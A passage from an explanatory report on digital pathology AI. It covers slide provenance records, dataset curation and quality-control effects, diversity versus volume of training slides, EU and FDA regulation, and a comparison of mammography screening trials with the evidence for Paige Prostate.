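Graz has far more material than either. *From slides to AI-ready maps* (Fiala, Plass and colleagues, 2025) reports that pathologists in Graz examined 7,430,001 slides from about a million cases between 1984 and 2019. Researchers can request slides from the university's biobank, a store of specimens and data for research. But the biobank supplies whole cases, because its records don't show which slide contains the tumour and which contains only fat or muscle. A colon case has about four slides and a pancreas case nearly 18, and someone has to look through them all.

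### What the records contain

BigPicture's metadata format links each image to a slide, each slide to a block, each block to a specimen, and each specimen to a person or animal. Contributors can attach a diagnosis at any of these levels and must mark it as "summary" or "distinct". A distinct statement is true of everything below it, while a summary statement is true of the whole group below it but not necessarily of each member.

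This deals with the problem of the man with twelve biopsy cores and cancer only in core 7. The contributor attaches "prostate cancer" to the case as a summary, so nobody should copy it to all twelve slides. The contributor can also attach it to the block for core 7 as a distinct statement. But a distinct statement implies that every section from the block shows cancer, and the first section may not. The format also makes the observer's name optional, so a developer may not be able to tell whether one pathologist or twenty supplied the labels.

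HISTAI has unusually full medical text, including the diagnosis, age, sex, descriptions of how the tissue looks to the naked eye and under the microscope, and the other diagnoses that the pathologist considered. The list of other diagnoses is valuable because it identifies cases that were hard to decide. However, the information is organised by case rather than by slide, and the average case has more than two slides.

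The technical record is less complete. File names show the stain and any unusual magnification. Two Leica models scanned most of the slides, and Hamamatsu or 3DHISTECH machines scanned some, but Nechaev and colleagues can't determine the exact model for an individual slide. Developers therefore can't check whether one diagnosis came mostly from one scanner. Hospital names are also missing, so developers can't keep sites separate when splitting the data.

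Fiala and colleagues concentrate on the contents of the image. Their tissue map is a small picture of the slide with three layers: the organ, the type of tissue, and any disease. Each layer uses standard medical codes, and the three fit into the red, green and blue channels of an ordinary image file. Software produces the map in four steps:

1. It cuts the slide into overlapping patches.
2. Separate classifiers judge whether each patch shows fat, other connective tissue, muscle, epithelium (lining tissue), nerve or disease. The organ comes from the existing record.
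3. Where two tissue classifiers both give a score above 50%, the software marks the area as uncertain, and where none does, it leaves the area unclassified.
4. It calculates the share of the specimen that each type covers, so that a researcher can search for slides that are, say, at least 20% muscle.

The team tested the idea on 99 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, not on Graz's own archive. The classifiers' accuracy on 27 test slides was between 90% and 95%, but only in areas people had already outlined, which leaves out many of the difficult borders. Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare tissue. Nerve made up 620 of 172,378 test patches, so a classifier that never labelled a patch as nerve would probably beat the reported 94.4%.

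The maps could save a lot of searching, but they would also affect what the next model learns. If the classifier mistakes an unusual tumour for normal tissue, a search for tumours won't find that slide, and the training set will lack the kind of case that software already gets wrong. Checking a random sample of the slides that the search rejected would show how often this happens. The maps also don't show how the laboratory prepared the tissue, which needs a separate record.

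### A provenance record for one biopsy

In the following invented example, a man had a prostate biopsy at a European hospital in March 2009. The laboratory put each of the twelve cores in its own block, and core 7 contained cancer. In June 2024 the hospital scanned the original slide of core 7 for an AI project.

| Field | Entry | Can the hospital recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Code 0417, also used for his second biopsy in 2015 | Yes, if it has kept the key that links codes to names |
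| Specimen and block | Core 7 of 12, block 7 | Yes, from the slide's label and the report |
| Position of the section in the block | Unknown | No |
| Collection route | Routine diagnosis; chosen in 2024 by a search for Gleason score 7 | Yes, if the team saves the search |
| Block age at scanning | 15 years | Yes, from the date the laboratory received the tissue |
| Fixation | Formalin, time unknown | The fluid, from the laboratory's written procedure; the hours, no |
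| Stain | H&E, March 2009; dye batch unknown | The type and rough date, yes; the batch, no |
| Scanner | Make, model, software version, 0.25 micrometres per pixel | Yes, if the header survives |
| Scan date | 12 June 2024 | Yes |
| Label source | One pathologist's report, 2009: Gleason 3+4 | Yes |
| Later changes to the label | Converted to grade group 2 in 2024; no second reading | Yes for 2024; earlier corrections only if the old system kept them |
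| Legal basis | Ethics approval in 2024 for research without new consent | The approval, yes; what the man was told in 2009, probably not |

The scanning fields are complete and the laboratory fields have gaps, because the scanner records its own settings and nobody timed the formalin.

Each entry should be marked as measured, inferred or unknown. If the laboratory's manual specified 24 hours in formalin, someone could fill in missing fixation times by entering "24 hours" for every biopsy that year, though one taken on a Friday afternoon may have stayed in formalin until Monday. An auditor could not then use these entries to check whether the model's errors vary with fixation time, because they would all be the same.

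The record needs the label in both its old and new forms. Converting 3+4 to grade group 2 is simple, but the conversion can't correct for changes in the grading rules since 2009. Some glands that pathologists then called pattern 3 now count as pattern 4. If a panel rereads the slide, the record should include its grade, with a date, beside the 2009 one, so that anyone can see which label a model learned from.

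Some of the losses can be reversed if the block survives. *De identified Digital Pathology Training* (Campanella, Veremis and Deonarine, 2025) reports that state rules require the laboratory at Mount Sinai, in New York, to keep blocks and slides for at least 20 years, so a 2009 block there should be kept until at least 2029. A hospital that keeps blocks for only ten years could have thrown out a block from the same year in 2019. A technician can cut a new section from a surviving block and record the dye batch and the depth, but the time in formalin would still be unknown. The new section would need its own record, showing that the block was 15 years old and the stain was fresh.

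Biobanks are trying to agree on a common list of fields. BBMRI-ERIC's *Scope of the MIABIS Digital Pathology (individual level)* describes the European biobank network's list, which draws on BigPicture's work and covers the donor, the slide, the scan and the file. As a minimum standard, it has to be modest enough for old collections to meet. BBMRI-ERIC's *Data describing DigitalPathology Assay* requires the specimen's identifier but makes the slide's own identifier optional. BBMRI-ERIC's *Data describing DigitalPathology Scan* requires the type of imaging, while the condition of the glass is optional.

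Adopting a standard also competes with other work for money and staff. In *Standardizing digital biobanks*, Brancato, Esposito and colleagues (2024) put the cost of accreditation under the international biobank standard at €15,000 to €25,000, plus staff time, and note that far from all biobanks follow common procedures.

### From archive to frozen dataset

Once the records are in place, a developer still has to choose the slides, and the order of the decisions matters. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) set out the steps for test sets in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, written on behalf of a committee of developers, pathologists and researchers. Most of the steps also suit training sets.

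Before looking at any slides, the developer defines the intended patients. If the software is meant to flag cancer in biopsies from men who have never been treated for prostate cancer, the developer excludes slides from men who have had radiotherapy but keeps slides with small folds, which laboratories produce every day. Without such a definition, nobody can judge whether a later exclusion is justified. The team that revised CAMELYON removed 26 slides from treated patients, which was right only for software that won't be used on such patients.

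For a test set, Homeyer and colleagues recommend taking every case over a fixed period, such as a year, from laboratories in several countries. They prefer new cases to archived ones because an archive assembled for another purpose has biases that are hard to correct. A training set can be selected differently. Radboud chose patients across the full range of Gleason scores, which gave its model more high-grade cancers to learn from, but a test set with the same mix would give a misleading estimate of how often the software raises a false alarm in practice.

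The developer should also calculate the size of the test set in advance. If the software detects 95% of cancers, and the developer wants to measure this to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, the number of cancers needed is

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

If 40% of the men have cancer, that requires about 1,140 men. If a tenth of them had their slides scanned on an older machine, that group would have only about 46 cancers, and the margin of error would be 6 points instead of 2. Homeyer and colleagues cite differences of more than 20% between subgroups, so a good average can hide a serious failure in one subgroup.

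Removing duplicates comes before dividing the data. Comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the files, finds exact copies but misses a second scan of the same slide, a second section from the same block, and the man's other biopsy from 2015. Finding those requires the identifiers in the provenance record. Grouping such images is usually better than deleting them, because if the software keeps only the first of two scans and that one is blurred, the next step will lose the slide.

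Duplicates can also span datasets. The SPIDER dataset contains patches from HISTAI slides, and HistAI trained its Hibou models on a larger collection that includes HISTAI. Anyone who tests Hibou on HISTAI or SPIDER is therefore testing it on slides from its training data.

The developer then excludes poor scans and records which ones and why. Homeyer and colleagues warn against removing defects that will occur in use. Software can help find poor scans, but in 2022 they didn't consider it mature enough to work without human supervision.

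Finally, the developer freezes a version of the dataset. A hash for each file and one for the whole list make any later change detectable, and they let an auditor confirm which slides a model used without seeing them. If a pathologist corrects ten labels or a patient withdraws, the developer creates version 2 and keeps the earlier scores recorded under version 1. For a test set, Homeyer and colleagues would also keep the slides secret and have an independent body run the test.

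### When cleaning changes the answer

Exclusion can change what a model learns, although it looks like the most technical of these steps. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by separating two steps that most software combines, detecting a defect and deciding what to do about it.

The team labelled every pixel as tissue, empty background or defect in 1,661 regions from 1,194 slides, covering 32 categories of cancer and tissue. Defects included folds, bubbles, blur, pen marks and dye. A network trained on part of this collection traced defects poorly on other slides. Its overlap with the hand-drawn outlines was 0.41 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. But a developer usually only needs to decide whether to keep or reject a patch, and the network's decisions matched those from the hand-drawn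 outlines for 89% to 94% of patches.

The rule kept a patch if at least 50% of it was tissue and at most 1% was defective. A pathologist who didn't know the rule's decisions looked at 100 patches, called 43 usable and 45 unusable, and was unsure about 12. Even with the hand-drawn outlines, the rule discarded 22 of the 43 usable patches, though it kept only one of the unusable ones. Nearly all the wrongly discarded patches had defects covering 5% to 10% of their area, but the pathologist could still read them. These figures don't give the error rate for routine slides, because only one pathologist judged the patches and the sample was deliberately full of defects.

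To see the effect on a model, the team trained networks to find cancer in 244 lymph node slides from CAMELYON16, always with 4,000 patches per slide.

| Which patches the network received | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random patches from the whole slide, including empty glass | 0.758 (the baseline) |
| Only patches with at most 50% background | Rose to 0.839 |
| Only patches with at most 10% or 20% defects | No clear change |
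| Only patches with at most 0.1% defects | Fell by 0.047 |

Removing empty glass helped because more of the 4,000 patches could then contain tumour. The strictest rule on defects may have reduced the number that did, because empty glass has few defects and passes easily, while real tissue often has a trace of one. The gain from removing empty glass is less impressive than it looks, since few developers would sample it anyway. The standard method of selecting tissue scored 0.886 on the same slides, but the comparison isn't exact because that method chose from a different pool of patches.

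On 27 of the 244 slides, the standard method included marks that the scanner had made outside the tissue, a flaw that didn't show in its score. On one slide with cancer, patches that were mostly background made up 19.5% of the input but received 95% of the network's attention, the weight it gives each patch. When the researchers removed those patches, the predicted probability of cancer fell from 0.959 to 0.153, and all three versions of the network changed from the right answer to the wrong one. The network's original answer had therefore depended largely on patches with little or no tissue. The researchers removed all the background patches together, so the experiment can't prove that the scanner mark was responsible.

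In a lung cancer experiment, allowing no defects reduced the number of available training patches from 45,211 to 25,748. The researchers then trained every network on the same number of patches from the same patients, to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. Accuracy was 87.4% with no defects allowed, 89.2% with a limit of either 1% or 5%, and 88.0% with no limit. These differences are small, and the test covered only ten patients. The types of mistake changed more than overall accuracy did. With no defects allowed, the network recognised cancer and normal tissue about equally well, while the looser rules made it better at recognising cancer than normal tissue. The test patches had no defects, so these results don't show how well the networks would perform on slides that do.

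Another option is to keep the defects and teach the model to ignore them. The team pasted real folds, bubbles and marks onto training images for a model that outlines tumours. The model's score on images with heavy added defects rose from 0.836 to 0.896, and its score on the original images stayed at 0.914. Blanking out areas of the same shape instead raised the score on the defective images only to 0.852. For software that will receive ordinary laboratory slides, this looks like a better use of bad patches than deleting them, though the defects in the test images were also pasted on.

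Exclusion can also remove healthy tissue. Parreño Centeno and colleagues cite a defect detector whose developers had selected tissue by colour strength, which left out pale areas such as fat and the air sacs of the lung. Because the detector had not been trained on these areas, it sometimes marked them as defects. If a developer used it to clean a lung dataset, it could remove normal lung from some slides and leave the tumour.

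### More slides, or slides from more places?

Strict exclusion leaves fewer slides for training, and whether that matters depends on how much each extra slide improves a model. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, covers 19 foundation models and 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, bowel, stomach or breast cancer. CONCH, trained on images and text together, performed best overall, and Virchow2, trained on images alone, came a close second. CONCH's lead shrank when there were few labelled slides or the feature to be predicted was rare.

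The researchers conclude that data diversity matters more than data volume. They also found that models trained on different collections learned partly different things, and that combining CONCH and Virchow2 beat the individual models in 55% of the tasks. Both findings fit the idea that slides from a new source add information that more slides from the old source don't.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows why this is plausible. If n slides come in equal groups of m from each hospital, and ρ is the correlation between slides from the same hospital, the number of independent slides that would carry the same information is about

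n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.05, 100,000 slides from five hospitals are equivalent to about 100 independent slides, while 10,000 slides from 50 hospitals are equivalent to about 913. A million slides from the original five would still be equivalent to only about 100. Strictly speaking, the formula applies only to estimating an average, such as the typical colour of a stain, and a neural network also learns many features that hospitals share. But for anything that varies mainly between hospitals, extra slides from the same hospitals add almost no information.

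The evidence from the models is less decisive, because they differ in design and training method as well as in their slides. CONCH's success may owe more to its training text than to the variety of its images. In the PathoROB tests, the models least affected by differences between hospitals were both larger and trained on more varied slides, so those results can't separate the effects of size and variety either.

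The case for volume has some support. *PathOrchestra* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 300,000 slides from only three centres, and its accuracy was above 95% on 47 of 112 tasks. Both the training slides and 51 of the test collections included public datasets, so some of the tests may have been easier than they seem. A good result from one large model also doesn't show that 30,000 slides from 30 centres would have done worse. Testing that would require training the same network several times, varying only the number of slides or only the number of hospitals.

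Rare diseases are the clearest reason to collect more slides. If a tumour appears on one slide in 10,000, a varied set of 10,000 slides will contain about one example. Graz's 7.4 million would contain about 740, though all from one institution. For common cancers, adding hospitals is the sensible priority, but for rare ones a developer needs both more hospitals and more slides. BigPicture's specialist groups are a reasonable way to seek both. Nobody outside HISTAI can count the hospitals behind its 60,110 slides, so the collection could be very useful for training or only slightly useful.

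### What the European Health Data Space will change

Adding hospitals requires more agreements like those that delayed BigPicture. CORDIS lists the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing electronic health data, among the changes in the project's environment. The law came into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on reusing data for research and product development apply from March 2029, and those for some types, including genetic and clinical trial data, apply from March 2031.

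Under the law, a developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If the body grants it, hospitals and other data holders must make the data available. Both companies and universities can apply, and training AI for health care is one of the permitted purposes. Patients can opt out of this reuse. Permit holders will work on the data inside a secure computer system and may take out only results that contain no personal data.

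This would give archives less control over who uses their slides. Today, a hospital that contributes to BigPicture can refuse a request through its own committee. From 2029, the access body will make that decision for data covered by the law, and a developer who wants slides from ten hospitals should no longer need to negotiate ten separate contracts. The secure system suits pathology because few developers could download a million slides. BigPicture has already demonstrated a way to run software on its slides through the Grand Challenge website without handing over the files.

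The law covers electronic data, so it will open radiology archives much further than pathology ones. It doesn't require hospitals to scan their old slides, and it might even make some slower to do so, because scanning a slide may create a duty to share the image.

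## Mammography and prostate biopsy software: where radiology's precedent holds and fails

Good records of the training data can't show whether the finished software helps patients. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden has tested this directly for mammography software. Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, reached the US market in 2021 after 16 pathologists had tried it on 527 archived slides.

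### 106,000 women, with and without AI

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with AI-supported reading. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. The software rated each examination for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas highlighted on the images.

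The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Radiologists missed some of these cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
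| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial doesn't establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and they succeeded. An interim analysis had already found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so a result of "no worse" is valuable in itself.

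The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones found at screening would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Later screening rounds should show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

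The trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they don't know whether the software works equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

The Swedish trial is a precedent for what radiology can do, but most radiology software went on sale without similar evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that reached the US market by 2023, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Randomised trials were reported for only six of the 691.

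### Sixteen pathologists and 527 slides

Paige Prostate reports whether a biopsy slide looks suspicious and, if so, marks the one spot most likely to be cancer. The pathologist must decide before seeing the software's answer. Paige trained the software on 33,543 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, under its licence to the hospital's archive. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service, describes these as mostly consecutive cases from 2013 to 2017.

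The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a summary of its decision, which Innolitics reproduces. In the main study, two specialists in urological pathology and 14 general pathologists each read 171 slides with cancer and 356 without. They read each slide first without the software and then immediately again with it. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant they wanted more stains or a colleague's opinion. The analysis counted "defer" as a positive answer.

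With the software, pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The average pathologist called 18 of the 171 cancer slides benign when working alone, and between five and six when using the software. Most corrections changed the answer to "defer", so in practice the software mainly prompted pathologists to investigate further. Only about three slides per pathologist went from "no cancer" to "cancer".

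Two of the general pathologists gained 24 and 19 points. Without them, the average gain would have been 5.3 points. The specialists gained 2.9 points on average.

The FDA expected the benefit in practice to be "substantially lower than 7.3%" per patient, for two reasons. If several of a man's cores contain cancer, missing it in one may not change his diagnosis. Pathologists also order extra stains when in doubt, which the study didn't allow. In its press announcement, however, the FDA said the software could "ultimately save lives", which the study didn't measure.

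The design probably exaggerated the software's benefit in other ways too. About half of the cancer slides had tumours no larger than 0.5 mm, which are easy to miss, so the software had more errors to correct. The company left out slides with blur, folds or other defects that made them hard to interpret. And because each assisted reading came straight after an unassisted one, part of the gain may have come from looking twice. A group that read each slide twice without the software would have shown how much.

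A separate test of the software alone used 728 slides from Sloan Kettering and 217 outside sites. Sensitivity was almost the same for both sources, but the software correctly cleared 96.7% of Sloan Kettering's benign slides and only 91.9% of the outside ones. The summary attributes the false alarms to defects such as pen marks and blur from uneven tissue thickness. Many laboratories prepared the slides, but one Philips scanner produced all the images, so the test did not measure how the software performs on images from other scanners.

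The Swedish researchers followed women for two years, while Paige's study measured decisions about old slides that affected nobody's treatment. A hospital in Utrecht has since tested the software on new patients. In its CONFIDENT-P trial, published in 2025, the laboratory switched every two weeks between reading with AI and its usual routine of ordering antibody stains in advance. Pathologists used fewer stains with AI, but a laboratory that orders them only for doubtful cases would save less. The trial was limited to one hospital, did not assign individual patients at random and wasn't designed to count missed cancers. It is useful evidence about cost and workflow, but it isn't equivalent to the Swedish trial.

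### Why the authorisation names a scanner

Before the FDA could authorise AI for slides, it had to decide whether pathologists could safely diagnose from scans. In 2017 it allowed Philips to market the first slide system for this purpose, after a study of about 2,000 cases found that diagnoses from scans were comparable to those from glass. In the study, sixteen pathologists at four sites made about 16,000 readings, according to HIT Consultant. Philips said at the time that European rules had allowed such use since 2014, NS Medical Devices reported.

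The decision applied to Philips's own combination of scanner and software, and AI products inherited the restriction. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate for images from the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, shown in Paige's own viewer. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* describes a rival product, whose authorisation names the same scanner, that rechecks biopsies pathologists have called benign. The FDA's rule for this type of software requires the label to state the specimen type and the necessary equipment, and requires the maker to describe situations in which the software may fail.

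This caution has a good technical basis. CT scanners report density on a fixed scale, with water at 0 and air at −1,000, but no such scale relates the colour of a pixel on a slide to the amount of dye in the tissue. Each make of slide scanner also records colour and sharpness differently. Mammograms don't have a fixed scale either, and the Swedish result likewise comes from one type of machine.

The restriction shows which scanners the maker has evidence for, but the software may also work on others. Paige trained its model on scans from a Leica machine and then tested it on scans from Philips. That is some evidence that the model still works when the scanner changes, yet the authorisation didn't cover Leica scanners.

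If a laboratory replaces its scanner with a model that the label doesn't name, there are three ways forward:

- The software company can test the new scanner and apply to the FDA again.
- It can use a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves future changes in advance. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, explains that the plan must describe each change, how the company will test it and what effect it may have. A plan could list several scanners, but few companies have used one.
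- The laboratory can validate the combination itself and take responsibility for it. In March 2025 a US court struck down an FDA rule that would have brought laboratories' own tests under much closer federal control.

Paige's authorisation names the exact scanner but specifies only H&E for the stain, with no recipe, brand or staining time. A laboratory can therefore change dye supplier without anyone applying to the FDA. This is odd, because staining can vary from day to day even within one laboratory. The slides from 217 outside sites give some reassurance, but the software's lower specificity on them suggests that a laboratory should recheck it whenever the stain changes.

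### 1,230 authorisations against 10

By June 2026 the FDA had listed 1,614 authorisations of medical devices with AI, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Its radiology panel had handled 1,230 and its pathology panel 10. Radiology gained 254 in 2025, more than 25 times pathology's total since 1995.

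The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A new version of a product can count as a new authorisation, and 399 entries are for imaging equipment with AI built in, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners. Even if all 399 belong to radiology, it still has 831 other entries. Laboratory AI for blood tests falls mostly under other panels, including haematology, which has 22 entries. The FDA also warns that its list is incomplete.

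Part of the remaining gap comes from the US system's reliance on precedent. A company can use the 510(k) route if its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 18 of radiology's 1,230 authorisations (1.5%) went through one of the two more demanding routes, compared with 6 of pathology's 10. Paige Prostate used one of these routes, De Novo, which is for new types of device. Later products can cite a De Novo device as their precedent. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions on the list had led to 181 further clearances, so pathology authorisations may grow faster now that the field has a few precedents.

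These figures count products authorised for sale. They don't measure how many hospitals use the products or how good the evidence for them is. Laurent cites an analysis of 1,357 devices in which only three had been tested for their effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival.

### European law: two device regulations and the AI Act

In the European Union, mammography software falls under the Medical Device Regulation. Slide software examines tissue removed from the body, so it falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Under both, an independent organisation has to assess software that helps diagnose cancer before it goes on sale. This is a bigger change for pathology, because under the previous law most makers of laboratory tests could certify their own products. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation also explicitly requires evidence of analytical performance, which includes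 whether a test gives the same result when repeated.

The same product can have different permitted uses in different markets. According to Sectra's *Paige Prostate Detect*, the European version marks the single most suspicious spot and also provides a heatmap of areas to review.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the training data. Because both kinds of software need an independent assessment, both count as high-risk AI. Article 10 of the Act requires developers to:

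- document where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it
- document how they labelled, cleaned and otherwise prepared the data
- examine the data for biases that could harm people, and take steps to reduce them
- identify gaps in the data and how to deal with them
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete
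- take account of the places and settings in which people will use the system

These duties also cover validation and testing data, and they fit the problems of old slides well. "As far as possible" should mean that a developer needn't produce a fixation time that nobody recorded in 1985, but the developer must still identify the gap, for example by marking the field "unknown" in a provenance record. The duty to look for bias should lead developers to check for site signatures.

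Article 10 doesn't apply to these products yet. According to Cooley, an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt says the EU is still developing the necessary standards and guidance. A product on sale before the 2028 deadline will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly, so the datasets behind today's software may never have to meet Article 10's requirements.

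The amendment also makes it easier to audit software for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Without data on ethnicity, for instance, a developer can't tell whether the software misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in another.

### What an auditor can repeat

Suppose a hospital asks an auditor to find out why its software missed a cancer. With a mammogram, the auditor has the DICOM header and can run the same version of the software on the stored image, but can't take the same picture again. An auditor investigating a biopsy has a worse record of how the laboratory made the slide but can repeat more of the process.

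| What the auditor repeats | What a different answer points to | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The software, on the same file | A change of version or a computing fault | Every fault in the image |
| The scan, from the same slide | Focus, colour or another scanner effect | Faults in staining, cutting, fixation and sampling |
| The section, from the same block | Stain, thickness or folds, or slightly different tissue | Faults in fixation and sampling |
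| The biopsy | The needle missed the cancer the first time, or the disease has changed | How the laboratory fixed the first sample |

The FDA's summary includes a test of the second kind. Staff at Sloan Kettering scanned 35 cancer slides and 36 benign ones on three scanners, each run by a different operator. The software gave the right answer on all three scans for every cancer slide, but it did so for only 30 of the 36 benign slides. When one operator scanned the benign slides three times on one machine, the software was right all three times on 32 of them. The summary's headline figures, 93.5% and 94.4%, are averages over single scans, so they don't show how many slides got inconsistent or repeatedly wrong answers.

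The glass slides were the same each time, so any change in the answer must have come from scanning. This is a stronger test than radiologists can usually run on patients, but the sample was small. With 30 out of 36, the true proportion could be from about 68% to 92%.

Software can give the same answer on every scanner and still be wrong. If tissue dried out before it reached the formalin, every scan shows the same damaged cells. If the needle missed the tumour, the slide will look benign on every scanner even though the man has cancer. To test how fixation affects the results, a laboratory has to divide fresh tissue and treat the pieces differently, which nobody can do with an archived block.

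### Equipment checks, stain checks and registries

The US Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires mammography departments to check their machines regularly by X-raying a phantom, a block of plastic containing test objects of known size. A fault in the machine shows up as a missing or blurred object. A physicist inspects the equipment every year, and the department has to follow up women with suspicious results.

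Human experts check the quality of pathology slides. In the US, the College of American Pathologists and the National Society for Histotechnology run HistoQIP, a programme in which experts score laboratories' slides for features including fixation, sectioning and staining. Britain has a similar scheme, UK NEQAS. These schemes cover preparation steps that a phantom for a slide scanner would not test. But the experts judge whether a slide is good enough for a pathologist, and software may fail on a slide that they score highly. Test slides with a dye-absorbing film are closer to a phantom. A laboratory could run one with each batch and compare the stain readings with the software's results.

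Radiology has also started to pool results from AI in use. The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, collects the AI's outputs from hospitals along with the radiologists' reports, so that a hospital can compare its results with other hospitals' results. A registry for pathology could work the same way, but it would need to record the stain, section thickness and scanner for each slide. Otherwise it might show that one laboratory had more false alarms without helping to explain why.

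A laboratory can detect a drop in the software's performance by counting false alarms. If it examines 1,000 benign slides a month and the software clears 94% of them, there will be about 60 false alarms. If a new batch of dye lowers the rate to 90%, there will be about 100. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 15, so the laboratory would notice within a month. Missed cancers are harder to count, because when the pathologist and the software both call a slide benign, nobody looks again. To find them, the laboratory would have to examine a random sample of those slides with antibody stains.

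Paige's workflow could make monitoring easier. Pathologists make a diagnosis before they see the software's answer, so a laboratory that saves their diagnoses from before and after has a running record of how often the software changes them, and whether later stains supported the change. In the Swedish trial, the software determined how many radiologists read each examination, and only one read most of the low-risk ones. Screening programmes learn what a single reader missed only when interval cancers appear. ecancer reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called for continuous monitoring if programmes adopt AI.

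### Is pathology better prepared?

Pathologists can argue that they are better placed than radiologists to use AI safely. Radiology departments in the US can generally buy authorised software and use it without testing it on their own patients. Laboratories must follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a federal law that sets requirements for staff qualifications, validation and quality control. Wang and Odabachian say these requirements extend to digital pathology. A laboratory must confirm that an authorised test performs as its maker states before using it for patients. If the laboratory modifies the test, for example by using a different scanner, it must establish the test's accuracy itself.

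The College of American Pathologists also has a guideline for laboratories that want to diagnose from scans. It recommends comparing at least 60 cases on glass and on screen, with at least two weeks between the two readings, and investigating if the readings agree in less than 95% of cases. Local testing of AI requires the same practices.

In this respect pathology has the better foundation, but its usual tests are too small for AI. Suppose 24 of the 60 cases are cancers and the software misses 5% of cancers. It would still have a 29% chance of finding all 24. Even if it missed 10%, the chance would be 8%. Sixty cases may be enough to reveal a badly adjusted scanner, but not a moderate loss of sensitivity, let alone one that affects only a rare type of tumour.

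### What carries over from radiology

The randomised trial is the part of radiology's precedent that best applies to pathology, which could run one with far fewer patients. The Swedish trial needed about 106,000 women because fewer than two in 1,000 had an interval cancer, but cancer is common among men who have a prostate biopsy. Suppose pathologists working alone detect cancer in 96% of the men whose biopsies contain it, and software raises this to 98%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 1,140 men with cancer in each group, or about 5,700 men in total if 40% have cancer.

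The researchers wouldn't have to wait two years to count reading errors either. A panel could re-examine the slides, with antibody stains where needed, to find any cancers the pathologists had missed. This would be a lot of work because each man has 12 or more cores, but there is no practical reason for prostate software to have weaker evidence than mammography software.

Other radiology methods need adapting. Equipment checks have to cover the stain as well as the scanner, and registries need laboratory data that no DICOM header contains. External validation has to vary both slide preparation and scanning. Paige's test on slides from 217 sites varied only the preparation. Rescanning one hospital's slides on several machines varies only the scanning.

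The economic case for mammography AI doesn't apply to prostate biopsy software. In Sweden, mammography AI saved work by replacing many of the second readings. In most laboratories only one pathologist reads a biopsy, so there is no routine second reading to replace, and Paige's software adds a step. Any saving has to come from faster reading or fewer extra stains, as in the Utrecht trial.

Radiology's precedent also fails because a biopsy slide shows much less of the organ than a mammogram does. A mammogram shows nearly the entire breast, so a radiologist or a program can look for a tumour anywhere in that image. A prostate core is about 1 mm thick, and a 4-micrometre section contains about 0.4% of that thickness. Software can read the slide perfectly and still miss a cancer in the tissue left in the block or in a part of the prostate that the needle never reached.
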